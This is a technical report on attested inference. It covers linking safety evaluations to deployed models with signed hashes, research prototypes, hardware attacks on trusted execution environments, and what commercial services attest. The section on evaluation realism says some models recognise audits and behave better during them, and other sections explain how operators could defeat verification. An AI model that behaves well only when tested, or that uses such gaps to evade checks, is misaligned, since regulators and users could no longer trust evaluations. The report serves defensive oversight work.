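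A single level is harder to assign in a supply chain, because the companies in it work at different levels. Suppose a vendor keeps full level 3 records but starts from a base model that has only a level 1 signature. Rating the finished model at level 3 would overstate what the vendor knows about its origin, while level 1 would ignore the vendor's own records. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends fallback methods that preserve any partial verification that is possible, but a single number can't represent a partial result.

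The alternative is a *profile*, which grades each property separately. The following grades are an illustration and don't come from any of the schemes.

| Property | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Ordinary software | TEE | TEE, with GPU evidence tied to it |
| Components | Weights | Also configuration, tokenizer and adapter | Also chat template and system prompt |
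| Frequency | At startup | Every hour | For every answer |
| Checker | The deployer | A firm the deployer chose | A body the regulator chose |
| Testing | Format only | Replayed and altered evidence | Faults caused on the running system |

A system's profile lists its grades for five properties, *p*₁ to *p*₅, and a user's minimum requirements are *r*₁ to *r*₅. The system is acceptable if *p*ᵢ ≥ *r*ᵢ for every property *i*. If a scheme instead uses a single scale, where level *n* requires at least grade *n* in every property, the system's level is its lowest grade.

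For example, provider A might have the profile (2, 0, 1, 2, 2), in the order of the table, and provider B might have (2, 2, 2, 0, 1). Both would be at level 0 on the ladder, A because its evidence covers only the weights and B because it checks its own system.

A hospital that wants to settle disputes over single answers might require (1, 2, 2, 0, 0). It doesn't need an outside verifier because it runs its own, so it can accept B but not A. A regulator that wants an independent check of the weights every hour might require (1, 0, 1, 2, 1), and would accept A but not B. Neither could use the ladder to choose between the two providers.

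Profiles also have drawbacks. Three grades for each of five properties allow 3⁵ = 243 combinations, while the ladder has only three levels. Buyers have to know what they need, and many will not. A vendor could also advertise evidence for every answer while signing it with a software key. The scheme can prevent this by making one grade depend on another, such as allowing a frequency grade above 0 only if the signing key has at least grade 1.

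A scheme can also use only a few levels and grade the remaining features separately. The Universal Manifest Working Group's *Universal Manifest v0.4*, a working draft from outside the AI field, keeps its optional features out of its trust tiers, and an implementer adds them separately to a claim of conformance.

For attested inference, the most useful arrangement is probably a published profile of separate grades, with a few named minimums. A regulator could define a "lending" minimum, and a hospital group could define another for clinical advice. Buyers could then cite one name in a contract and still see the separate grades. Each grade would also need a date, a software version and the name of whoever assigned it, because a grade of 2 for testing is worth less if the deployer assigned it.

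## Can the evidence link a safety evaluation to the model that answers users?

A regulator who asks for attested inference usually wants to know whether the model that answers users has passed a safety evaluation. An evaluator can also run the evaluation on an attested machine. If one signed record ties the result to a model's root hash, and another shows that the service runs a model with the same hash, the service is running the model that was evaluated.

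*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the model behind the service was the one in the published evaluation. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't show which names correspond. Anthropic came closest. It stated that it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

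Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents. A tester can record the hash and request the same version later. Without hardware evidence, though, the tester relies on Replicate to run that version.

### The chain as four signed statements

Suppose a regulator lets hospitals use only models that pass a test on drug doses. A complete chain would contain these statements:

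```
Rule         signed by the regulator
             test code c, questions d, minimum score

Evaluation   signed by the attested test machine
             model hash m, test code c, questions d, score r

Server       signed by the attested serving machine
             model hash m, receipt key k

Answer       signed with receipt key k
             model hash m, hash of request, hash of answer
```

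The verifier checks the signatures and the measurements of both machines. It then confirms that *c* and *d* match the regulator's rule, that *r* reaches the minimum, that *m* is the same in the last three statements, and that *k* signed the answer. If all of this holds, the hospital's answer came from a model that passed the regulator's test. Without the first statement, a developer could write an easy test and produce valid evidence of a perfect score.

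*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends also recording when and where the operator deployed the approved version, and who can change it. An investigator could then tell whether a disputed answer came from a limited pilot or the full release.

### Settings outside the hash

An answer depends on more than the weights:

answer = filter( sample( model( system prompt, question ), settings ) )

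If *m* covers only the weights, the operator can change everything else after the test, and all four statements will still pass.

| Outside the hash | Possible change after the test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator deletes an instruction to refer dosing questions to a clinician | The model recommends doses that it withheld in the test |
| Adapter | The operator loads extra weights trained on unsafe answers | The server computes with *W* + *BA* instead of *W* |
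| Sampling settings | The operator raises the temperature | Answers that were rare in the test become common |
| Output filter | The operator switches off a program that blocks dangerous answers | Users see answers that the filter blocked in the test |

*Temperature* controls how often a model picks less likely words. The model gives each possible next token a score *z*, and the probability of token *i* at temperature *T* is:

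p(i) = exp( z(i)/T ) / Σ exp( z(j)/T )

Suppose a model given a dangerous request has only two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 2. At a temperature of 0.3, the model picks the harmful token with probability 1/(1 + e^(2/0.3)), or about once in 800 attempts. At a temperature of 1, it does so about once in eight.

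Services built on the same model already differ in this way. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure filters the output of OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own service doesn't apply that filter. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) distinguishes an audit of a model from an audit of a deployed system, because the same weights can behave differently depending on the provider, region, customer tier or date.

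The remedy is to include all of these items in the component tree or the measured machine image. But then even correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt changes the evidence and breaks the link to the test result. A component tree at least shows which part changed, so the regulator can decide whether to require a new test.

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for that decision. A large change in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, and a measurable drift in outputs would require updated documentation. The provider would have to log and disclose any change to the system prompt, a filter or a similar component. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

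### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a research prototype of most of this chain at the University of Cambridge. It uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and has three steps:

1. *Prepare (optional).* The developer sends an encrypted model to an enclave, which quantizes it and attests to the hashes of both versions.
2. *Audit.* The developer sends the encrypted model to a new enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test, then publishes a single overall result and an attestation in a transparency log.
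3. *Inference.* Another enclave downloads the earlier attestations and loads the model. It shuts down if the model's hash is not the expected one. With each answer, it returns an attestation covering the model hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The developer never shows the weights to the auditor. The auditor shares the test code and questions with the regulator but hides them from the developer, so the developer can't train the model on them. The public sees the hashes, the result and the enclave's software. Customers can't tell from these whether the test was demanding, so they have to rely on the regulator. The developer and the auditor must also trust Amazon, which makes the enclave hardware.

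The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit quantized weights on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. XSum tests summaries of news articles, MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and ToxicChat tests responses to real user messages, some of them attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
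| Precision of weights | 4 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| XSum similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The median summary had 38 tokens, so writing 500 of them at 1.84 tokens per second would take nearly three hours. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but in their own figures that ratio is for CPUs without an enclave, and the ratio with an enclave is about 48.

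Most of this penalty comes from running the model on CPUs. Wang and colleagues reported that the throughput gap between normal and confidential mode on an H100 was only 11.5% to 20.2% as they raised the number of simultaneous requests. Schnabl and colleagues also expected that each model could use only one confidential GPU, but the Blackwell servers that Asad and Grunseid tested encrypt the links between several GPUs.

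A more basic weakness is that the developer may audit the quantized model and serve the original. The two have different hashes, and the attestation from the first step links them. Schnabl and colleagues consider the audit of the smaller model a valid approximation, although the GPU version scored 7.5 percentage points higher on MMLU, which they attribute to differences in precision and context length. A developer might also train a model that behaves well only after quantization, the reverse of the poisoning attack that Sharif describes. A regulator who wants a strict link should require the audited and served models to have the same hash.

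Two details of the protocol also need correcting before anyone implements it. First, in the audit pseudocode, the enclave attests to the hashes of the model and the test but not to the result, although the text says the attestation covers all three. Anyone who copied the pseudocode would publish a result that the developer could replace. Second, the benchmarks used particular system prompts and temperatures between 0.1 and 0.3, but the hash check in the third step covers only the model. A verifier would have to confirm from the measured software that users get the same settings.

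### A pilot with a proprietary model

Trask, Messing and colleagues applied a similar method to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in *Double Blind Evals* (2026). They tested it in an H100 enclave on private questions from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and on a separate private set with Singapore's AI Safety Institute. A 2024 pilot by the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic had used the much older GPT-2 and five rows of data.

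Both parties must approve the code before it runs, even though each may want to hide part of its own. The software therefore lets hidden code call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the hardware manufacturers not to help Google read the questions. The procedure ends by shutting down the enclave, so it provides evidence about the evaluation but none about the Gemini service that customers use.

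### PAL\*M

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend attestation from the test to the model's history. Their research prototype runs on Intel TDX with an H100. For each operation, measured software hashes the inputs and outputs and binds them to the report data of a TDX quote, along with the operation's name and a challenge. It can attest to:

- the preprocessing of a dataset, or the distribution of an attribute in it, such as word length
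- training, fine-tuning and quantization
- a score on a benchmark
- one answer, or an answer within a longer chat

The evaluation record and the inference record both contain hashes of the model and tokenizer. The evaluation record also contains hashes of the test data and score, and the inference record contains hashes of the prompt and answer. If the model and tokenizer hashes match, the records link the evaluation to the model that produced the answer, and a fine-tuning record can extend that link back to the base model. Neither record has a separate field for the system prompt, sampling settings or output filter.

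When an operation uses the GPU, the evidence includes the GPU's own attestation token. The virtual machine also sets up an encrypted session with that GPU before the operation starts, so the operator can't substitute an unprotected GPU later.

Large datasets need a different kind of hash. They may not fit in protected memory, so they stay on the host's disk, where the host can alter them, and training programs read the records in random order. An ordinary hash of the records in the order of reading would differ on every run. PAL\*M uses a *multiset hash*, which turns each record *d* and its position into a number and multiplies the numbers modulo a 2,048-bit prime *q*:

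MSH = h(d₁ || 1) × h(d₂ || 2) × … × h(dₙ || n) mod q

The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. If the software asks for record 2 and the host returns record 5, the software hashes record 5 with position 2, and the product changes. The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. For programs that read part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree. They also provide a record that links a dataset's multiset hash to its ordinary hash, since a publisher may have released only the ordinary hash.

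The table gives the extra running time compared with the same TDX machine without PAL\*M's measurements.

| Operation | Dataset in memory | Dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing 1% of BookCorpus, a collection of novels | 0.4% | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.1% |
| Testing the same models on MMLU | 0.9–2.6% | 8.3–12.6% |

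Chantasantitam and colleagues report lower percentages for the larger overheads because they divide the extra time by the total time, which includes the extra time, instead of by the original time. The difference is greatest in their single-inference test, where they give an overhead of 66% for Llama-3.1-8B although the running time almost tripled, from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. Most of the increase came from hashing the 15 GB model. In a session of 50 prompts, the running time rose by only 12.8%.

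### A public manifest for grant evaluation

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) is about public agencies that use a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to hide the model and the scoring rubric so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Applicants want proof that the agency used the model and rubric it declared.

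When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a *reference manifest* that lists hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and runtime software, and puts it in a transparency log. For each proposal, an attested machine then signs a bundle that includes the model's assessment, a timestamp, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned text and the full model input. A human panel makes the funding decision.

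Bicakci presents only a design, with no implementation or measurements. The design assumes that the processor measures the weights, or a pointer to them, at launch. On TDX or SEV-SNP, an implementer would need one of the binding methods described earlier, such as a root hash in the measured configuration.

The manifest is useful because it covers the instructions as well as the model. If the agency quietly changed the rubric halfway through a funding round to give more weight to commercial impact, the rubric's hash would no longer match. The manifest doesn't list sampling settings, so the agency would have to put them in the measured configuration.

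The software that cleans the documents runs outside the TEE. If it deleted a paragraph of preliminary results, the bundle would still contain correct hashes of both the original file and the shortened text, and every signature would be valid. An auditor would notice the deletion only by repeating the cleaning on the original. Bicakci also recommends that an independent body keep the manifest, because an agency that controls it has a conflict of interest.

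The manifest identifies an approved model but doesn't include an evaluation result. Adding the hash of a signed evaluation to the manifest would link the approval to the evaluation.

### From identical files to safe behaviour

If the tested and served models have the same SHA-256 hash, and measured software computed both hashes from the files it loaded, this is very strong evidence that the files are identical. It is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use.

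The safety evaluation may have been too small to detect rare harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 500 randomly chosen requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be about 0.6%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of the same result, (1 − 0.006)^500. At a million similar requests a day, that rate would mean about 6,000 harmful answers a day.

The score may also be inflated. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. They also cite a developer that tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the best one. An attested record of that variant would be accurate even if its score were partly due to luck. Keeping the questions in an enclave reduces both problems, because the developer can't read them and the auditor can limit the number of attempts.

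Even a good test may use different requests from those that users send. Let *g*(*x*) be the probability of a harmful answer to request *x*, and *P*(*x*) the share of requests that are *x*. The overall rate of harm is:

Σ P(x) g(x)

Matching hashes and settings keep *g* the same, but *P* can differ between the test and real traffic. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of ordinary requests and 20% of attempts to bypass its safeguards. If such attempts make up 1.78% of the test, as they do in ToxicChat, the harm rate in the test is about 0.45%. If they make up 10% of real traffic, the harm rate there is about 2.1%.

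A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) studies audits in which a second AI model invents a scenario and simulates the results of the tested model's actions. It cites earlier work in which models compared an audit transcript with a matching transcript from real use and rated the audit as less realistic 95% of the time. A model that refuses a dangerous request in such an audit could comply with the same request from a user, even though its hash is unchanged.

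The study made its tests more realistic in two ways. It had the tested model choose the most realistic of several possible next steps for the auditor, and it ran the tested model inside real agent software, such as Claude Code, with matching system prompts and tool definitions. An attested evaluation could use the second technique and include the same prompts and tool definitions in the hash. The test would then be harder to recognise, and the verifier could confirm that users get the configuration that the evaluator tested.

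## When can valid evidence mislead a verifier?

A verifier that accepts a quote assumes that the hardware's signing key is still secret, the quote describes the machine that handles the request, the machine hasn't changed since the measurement, the measured code does what its reviewers believe, and the reference values describe the right system. If any of these assumptions is false, the verifier's conclusion can be wrong even if every check passes.

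MAI-1's levels catch some of these failures. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes another set of levels, aimed mainly at changes after startup. Its *Hardware* profile checks the processor and firmware, *Workload* adds the software image, and *Full* adds repeated checks of the running system. The framework comes from staff at MITRE, an American non-profit, and the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary. The May 2026 text is a draft for public review, and a reference implementation is still to come.

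### The signing key is no longer secret

Anyone who extracts the key that signs a processor's quotes can sign invented measurements on an ordinary computer. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik showed in October 2025 that this is practical. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses an interposer, a device that sits between a server's memory modules and their slots and observes the encrypted traffic. They say they obtained secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

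They also forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. This detail comes from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a related attack, Battering RAM, largely to the way current server processors encrypt memory:

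ciphertext = E( key, address, data )

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times, so an observer can recognise repeated values. A version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks by including in the encryption a value that changed on every write. Server processors would need new encryption hardware to do this, so a firmware update can't fix them.

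The stolen CPU keys also undermine NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. A confidential GPU relies on the CPU to protect the software that controls it, so an attacker with a forged CPU quote can run AI workloads with no TEE protection.

The attacker needs physical access to the server and, according to Briefly's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, control of the operating system kernel. An operator who owns the server has both. The attack takes three minutes according to Briefly and about 15 according to the forum post.

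| Attack | Products affected | Access needed | Reported cost and time | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Physical | Under $1,000; under 45 minutes | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | A low-cost device | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory; NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, through the CPU's keys | Physical, plus the kernel | Under $1,000; 3 to 15 minutes | Out of scope |
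| BadFuse, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Host software and firmware | Not reported | No action needed |
| Fabricked, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC | Host software | Not reported | Firmware updates |

"Out of scope" means that the manufacturer never promised to stop this type of attack. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that its position on memory interposers hasn't changed. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. AMD does sometimes fix problems outside its stated scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from December 2025 for a different flaw that also requires physical access.

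The last two attacks in the table need no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret seed from which an EPYC Milan processor derives its signing keys. Milan was AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD designed the keys so that old, vulnerable firmware could not pose as new firmware. In simplified form, the seed for firmware version *v* is:

s[255] = root seed
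s[v−1] = H( s[v] )

Firmware at version 10 can compute the seed for version 9 by hashing its own seed, but it can't reverse the hash to get the seed for version 11. An attacker who installs old firmware and extracts the root seed can compute the seed for every version, and can therefore sign reports that claim the latest one.

AMD told Shen and Qin that no action was necessary, because their attack, BadFuse, depends on a flaw that the company had already disclosed. The earlier disclosure doesn't help a verifier, because a server's owner can still reinstall the old firmware. For customers who distrust the host, the safest policy is to reject all Milan processors.

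The Fabricked attack is easier to deal with. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes how a malicious host could use it to read and write a virtual machine's memory and forge its reports. Shen and Qin say AMD has issued updates with higher version numbers for this and similar flaws, so a verifier can raise the minimum version it accepts.

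No conformance level detects a stolen key. MAI-1's C2 tests include invalid quotes, but a quote signed with a stolen key is valid. Spina and colleagues rely on the cloud provider's building security to prevent physical attacks, and their table of keys lists the hardware key as "not extractable".

### Revocation, location and a second manufacturer

Manufacturers can revoke the certificate for a stolen key, but only after somebody discovers the theft. Until then, an attacker can use the key to sign quotes for any number of fake servers. The owner of an Intel platform can also factory-reset it to create a new platform identity, but the same attack will work on the new keys if the attacker still has the machine.

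Interposer attacks require access to the machine, so another remedy is to prove who controls it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. A verifier checks that the platform identity in the quote matches the one in the statement. If an attacker extracts a key from a server bought second-hand, the forged quotes will contain an identity that no cloud company has endorsed.

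The document is an individual Internet-Draft by three Intel employees, dated 23 July 2026. Intel has also released the first version of a tool for these endorsements, which extracts platform identities, according to Benny_Intel, a moderator on the company's forum. Ritual's employee writes in the forum post that AMD has announced nothing equivalent. *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsement by organisations, across different kinds of TEE, as a defence against physical attacks.

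An endorsement identifies an owner, but it doesn't show where the machine is or whether anyone has opened it. The Proof of Cloud alliance tries to establish this by having people confirm that a provider controls particular hardware. These checks scale poorly because somebody has to check each processor. A planned second tier would use the method in the 2025 paper *Proof of Cloud* to tie the processor's identity to a virtual Trusted Platform Module, and a third would monitor machines continuously. Neither tier was running when the forum post appeared.

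Evidence from Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves already includes the cloud company's signature, which identifies the machine as its own. According to the forum post, evidence from Google's TDX machines had no such signature, so anyone could run Google's published firmware at home and produce attestation that looked the same. The post also said that Google was reportedly working on this.

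The value of a proof of location depends on who the customer distrusts. If an AI company rents servers from a cloud, the cloud's signature shows that the AI company can't easily attach an interposer. If the AI company owns the data centre, the signature comes from the party under suspicion. This applies to Meta, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. The security company Trail of Bits audited that system in 2025, and its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says that Meta had to add controls on which processors clients could trust, and that Meta published the identities of its authorised hosts. These measures stop an outsider from posing as Meta with a key stolen elsewhere, but they can't stop Meta from attacking its own servers.

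The MITRE framework lets customers choose which signatures they accept. Under its strictest setting, "Provider-Independent", they accept only certificates that lead directly to the chip manufacturer. On Azure, this would exclude Microsoft's signature and therefore the evidence that the machine is in Microsoft's data centre.

If a verifier required evidence from two manufacturers, an attacker would have to steal two keys. For example, a customer could send each request to an Intel server and an AMD server and compare the answers. But TEE.fail works on both companies' chips, so if the servers are in the same building, stealing the second key takes little extra effort. Honest answers may also differ slightly between machines. And both servers would hold the prompt, so an attacker could read it by compromising only one of them.

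Combining a CPU quote with an NVIDIA report doesn't give this protection, even though the two come from different manufacturers, because the GPU's security depends on the CPU.

### The quote describes another machine

In a relay attack, which requires no stolen key, the operator returns a genuine server's quote but receives the customer's prompt on a different machine. Binding the connection key to the quote prevents this if the customer's software checks that the two match.

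Spina and colleagues count this binding as part of the platform evidence, so even their Hardware profile should detect a relay. MAI-1 doesn't require an attested connection at any level. From C1 upwards, the signed receipt would show that an answer came from the wrong machine, but by then the customer has already sent that machine the prompt.

Many services break the binding by accident because their load balancers and firewalls decrypt each connection before passing it on. The customer then sees the load balancer's key instead of the attested server's. The framework suggests using load balancers that forward the encrypted connection without decrypting it, or adding a second encrypted channel that ends inside the attested machine. Cohere's proxy adds such a channel.

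A valid quote can also be out of date. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's attestation report originally contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client, so an attacker who compromised a TEE once and copied its keys could have kept presenting the same report from a fake server. Meta now includes a random value from each connection in the report. MAI-1 tests for replayed tokens starting at conformance level C1.

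GPU evidence must be bound to the CPU's evidence separately. The framework derives the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the CPU's, such as the connection key and the verifier's challenge, and requires a report from every GPU in the server. This rules out an old GPU report, but not a fresh one from a GPU in another server. The verifier therefore still depends on the measured software to accept only GPUs attached to the server. MAI-1's C2 adds GPU evidence but doesn't specify how to bind it to the CPU's.

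### The machine changes after the measurement

A launch measurement stays the same whatever happens to the machine later, so neither of the following attacks would alter it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that could let a malicious host corrupt the register that a running program uses to find its working data. AMD has released mitigations for this flaw. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* reports that a host could make a virtual machine lose its recent changes to memory.

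Attackers could also target the weights after the loader has checked them. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) uses Rowhammer as its test case for extending attestation to such attacks.

More frequent quotes help only if each one contains a new measurement. If a server signs the same launch measurement every minute, later quotes provide no more information about the running system than the first. The MITRE framework therefore has software inside the TEE collect new evidence, by default every 60 seconds. The software hashes the tables the kernel uses to direct system calls, lists loaded kernel modules, and compares running processes and network connections with approved lists.

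Checking more often reduces the number of answers an altered system can send before the next check. Suppose someone alters the lender's system just after a check, and the new state persists. At MAI-1's C1, with one measurement an hour, the lender could send up to 200 answers before the next check, compared with three or four if checks ran every minute.

An attacker may also make a change and reverse it. If the change lasts *d* seconds and checks come every *T* seconds, the chance that a check falls within it is *d*/*T*, provided the attacker can't predict the schedule. The chance of missing *n* such changes is:

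(1 − d/T)ⁿ

With *d* = 6 and *T* = 60, the chance of missing one change is 90%, and the chance of missing all 20 of 20 changes is about 12%. With hourly checks, the chance of missing all 20 would be about 97%. The framework also recommends letting verifiers request an immediate check, which makes the schedule harder to predict.

These measures don't work against an attacker who has stolen the signing key. The attacker can write the measurements directly, so there is no need to hide a change from the measuring software. Each new quote contains the correct nonce, time and approved values, so the chance of detection is zero no matter how many quotes the verifier requests.

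The software that judges the evidence also runs inside or next to the TEE, and only its signed verdict leaves. This keeps private data in the machine, but an outsider can't repeat the judgement. The framework requires a server to be treated as failed if it stops reporting for about two intervals, and it puts verdicts in a public log. These rules expose missing or altered verdicts, but not false ones from compromised judging software. According to the draft, its basic kernel checks also miss attackers who redirect kernel functions without changing the tables.

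The Full profile would catch many changes to the operating system, but probably not a change to the weights. The framework checks weights once, when the server decrypts them, and does not cover attacks that alter only data. Hashing a 140 GB model again would take more than three minutes at Tinfoil's speed, longer than the 60-second interval. GPU hashing might be fast enough, but the hash would also have to cover the weights in GPU memory. MAI-1's drift metric might reveal a large change in the model's behaviour at C1 or C2, but it could easily miss a change that affected only a few kinds of request.

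### The measured code is flawed or accepts unmeasured settings

Approved code can behave differently depending on its inputs. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system read a file of environment variables after the measurement. Programs consult these settings at startup, so an insider at Meta could have used a variable to load malicious code, and the attestation would still have passed. Meta now restricts the characters these variables can contain and rejects dangerous variables.

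The auditors found the same weakness in the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. The host supplies these tables, and the measurement didn't cover them. A malicious host could have described a fake device and gained access to protected memory through it. Meta wrote a bootloader that verifies signatures on the tables, so a change now affects the measurement.

A third mistake was that the client accepted the firmware version in the report, although compromised firmware can report a false one. Meta's client now compares that version with the one in AMD's signed certificate. This fix relies on old firmware being unable to derive newer keys, a property that Shen and Qin broke on Milan.

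Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Meta fixed 16 before launch and partly fixed four. It did not fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and explained why. Trail of Bits recommends more *negative testing*, in which testers supply malicious inputs or make components misbehave.

MAI-1's C2 includes some negative tests, but they check the evidence, not the code or its settings. A system with WhatsApp's original flaws could therefore pass.

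The MITRE framework's Workload profile covers settings better. It calls for hashes of system prompts and filter rules, and for a signed list of the model's weights, tokenizer and configuration. If the lender changed the debt limit in its prompt from 40% to 30%, the hash would no longer match. However, the profile covers only files on the approved list, and it can't find a bug in approved code. The Full profile might detect what an intruder does after exploiting such a bug, such as making the server open an unexpected network connection.

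### The deployer chose the reference value

The simplest deception is for a provider to publish the hash of a small model as the reference value for a large one. A server with unmodified hardware and software would then load the small model, measure it correctly and pass verification.

The framework has a partial defence. The platform vendor supplies the reference values for the kernel, operating system and monitoring software, and the customer who deploys an application can't override them. This stops a dishonest employee of that customer from approving a modified kernel. But the customer still sets the reference values for its own application, and an AI provider that builds the whole platform sets all the reference values.

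The framework calls for the developer's signature on the list of model files. This catches the substitution if the provider is serving another developer's open-weight model, because the small model's hash won't match the signed list. It doesn't help when the provider is also the developer.

MAI-1's higher levels don't solve this either. They require an independent verifier and a transparency log entry, but the published tests don't include recomputing the hash from the model's files.

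Outsiders also need to know what a software measurement represents. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress towards images that others can rebuild, but hasn't fully achieved this. Google signs the measurements of its virtual machine firmware and publishes the binary. According to the forum post, it doesn't publish the source code, so outsiders can't trace the measurements back to source code, as with Prem's images.

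## Who offers attested inference, and does any rule require it?

Customers can already buy attested inference, mostly from specialist companies. The largest model developers don't yet sell it to everyone. Much of the evidence providers supply identifies the server's software but not the model. The EU AI Act doesn't require attested inference, and the main American measures rely on auditors instead.

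### What each service's evidence identifies

Companies sell most attested inference services as a way to protect privacy. A hospital that wants to keep patient records from its inference provider needs to know that the server's software can't leak them, and the choice of weights hardly matters for that purpose. A regulator needs to know which model answered, so evidence designed for the hospital may be of little use to the regulator.

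Tinfoil comes closest to serving both. Its measured configuration uses Modelwrap to commit the server to one model root hash. Tinfoil also names the model server that produced each response in a header, and the customer can look up that server's release in the router's published list. Outsiders may be unable to contact the model server directly, because it restricts incoming connections. They can check the release files offline, but they rely on the attested router to confirm that the server is running that release.

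Phala sells access to many models through a gateway that runs in an Intel TDX machine. According to Phala's *Attestation report*, the quote covers the customer's nonce and the gateway's public keys, and a runtime register holds a hash of the file that lists the gateway's containers. This evidence identifies the gateway, but a customer can't learn anything about the model from it. Earlier versions of the interface also returned the upstream model's attestation at the same address, but Phala has moved the upstream checks to a signed receipt for each response and a separate record called the "attested session".

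The report also includes a source code repository and version, but the gateway's own software supplies those fields. Phala advises customers not to rely on them and to compare the container hash with a list obtained independently.

The difference matters most for closed models. Phala's catalogue page *OpenAI* lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. It offers a "gateway report" as the attestation, along with an "attested upstream" session. The gateway report can't identify GPT-5.5's weights, and the session could do so only if the model's operator supplied evidence that covers them.

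Cohere's list of what its evidence covers includes the firmware, kernel, inference workload, container policy and GPU state, but not a hash of the weights. Every response includes an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check, which Cohere describes as proof of the policy, CPU, GPU and software. Unless the approved policy also fixes the weights, two models running on the same software could produce the same evidence.

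Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute power features in the companies' own devices and apps, so the user doesn't request a named model. *OpenPcc* (2026), a research design for an open alternative, calls Google's assurances difficult to verify.

| Service | What the evidence identifies | Does it identify the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Machine image, configuration and model root hash | Yes |
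| Phala | Gateway software; upstream checks are in the receipt and session | Not in the main report |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Firmware, kernel, workload, container policy and GPU state | No weights hash listed |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Server software | Unclear |
| Google Private AI Compute | Server software | Unclear |

A customer with enough engineers can also build its own service. Google Cloud rents virtual machines that attest both an AMD processor and an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. The customer could load an open-weight model and bind the model's root hash to the quote by any of the methods described earlier. The customer would then know exactly which model was running, but would have to maintain the reference values and the measured software.

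### The largest model developers

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated the readiness of 20 methods of governing inference, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. None of the four offered attested inference through its model interface. Google and Amazon sold confidential machines as infrastructure, but customers of their model services couldn't request that protection for a prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference.

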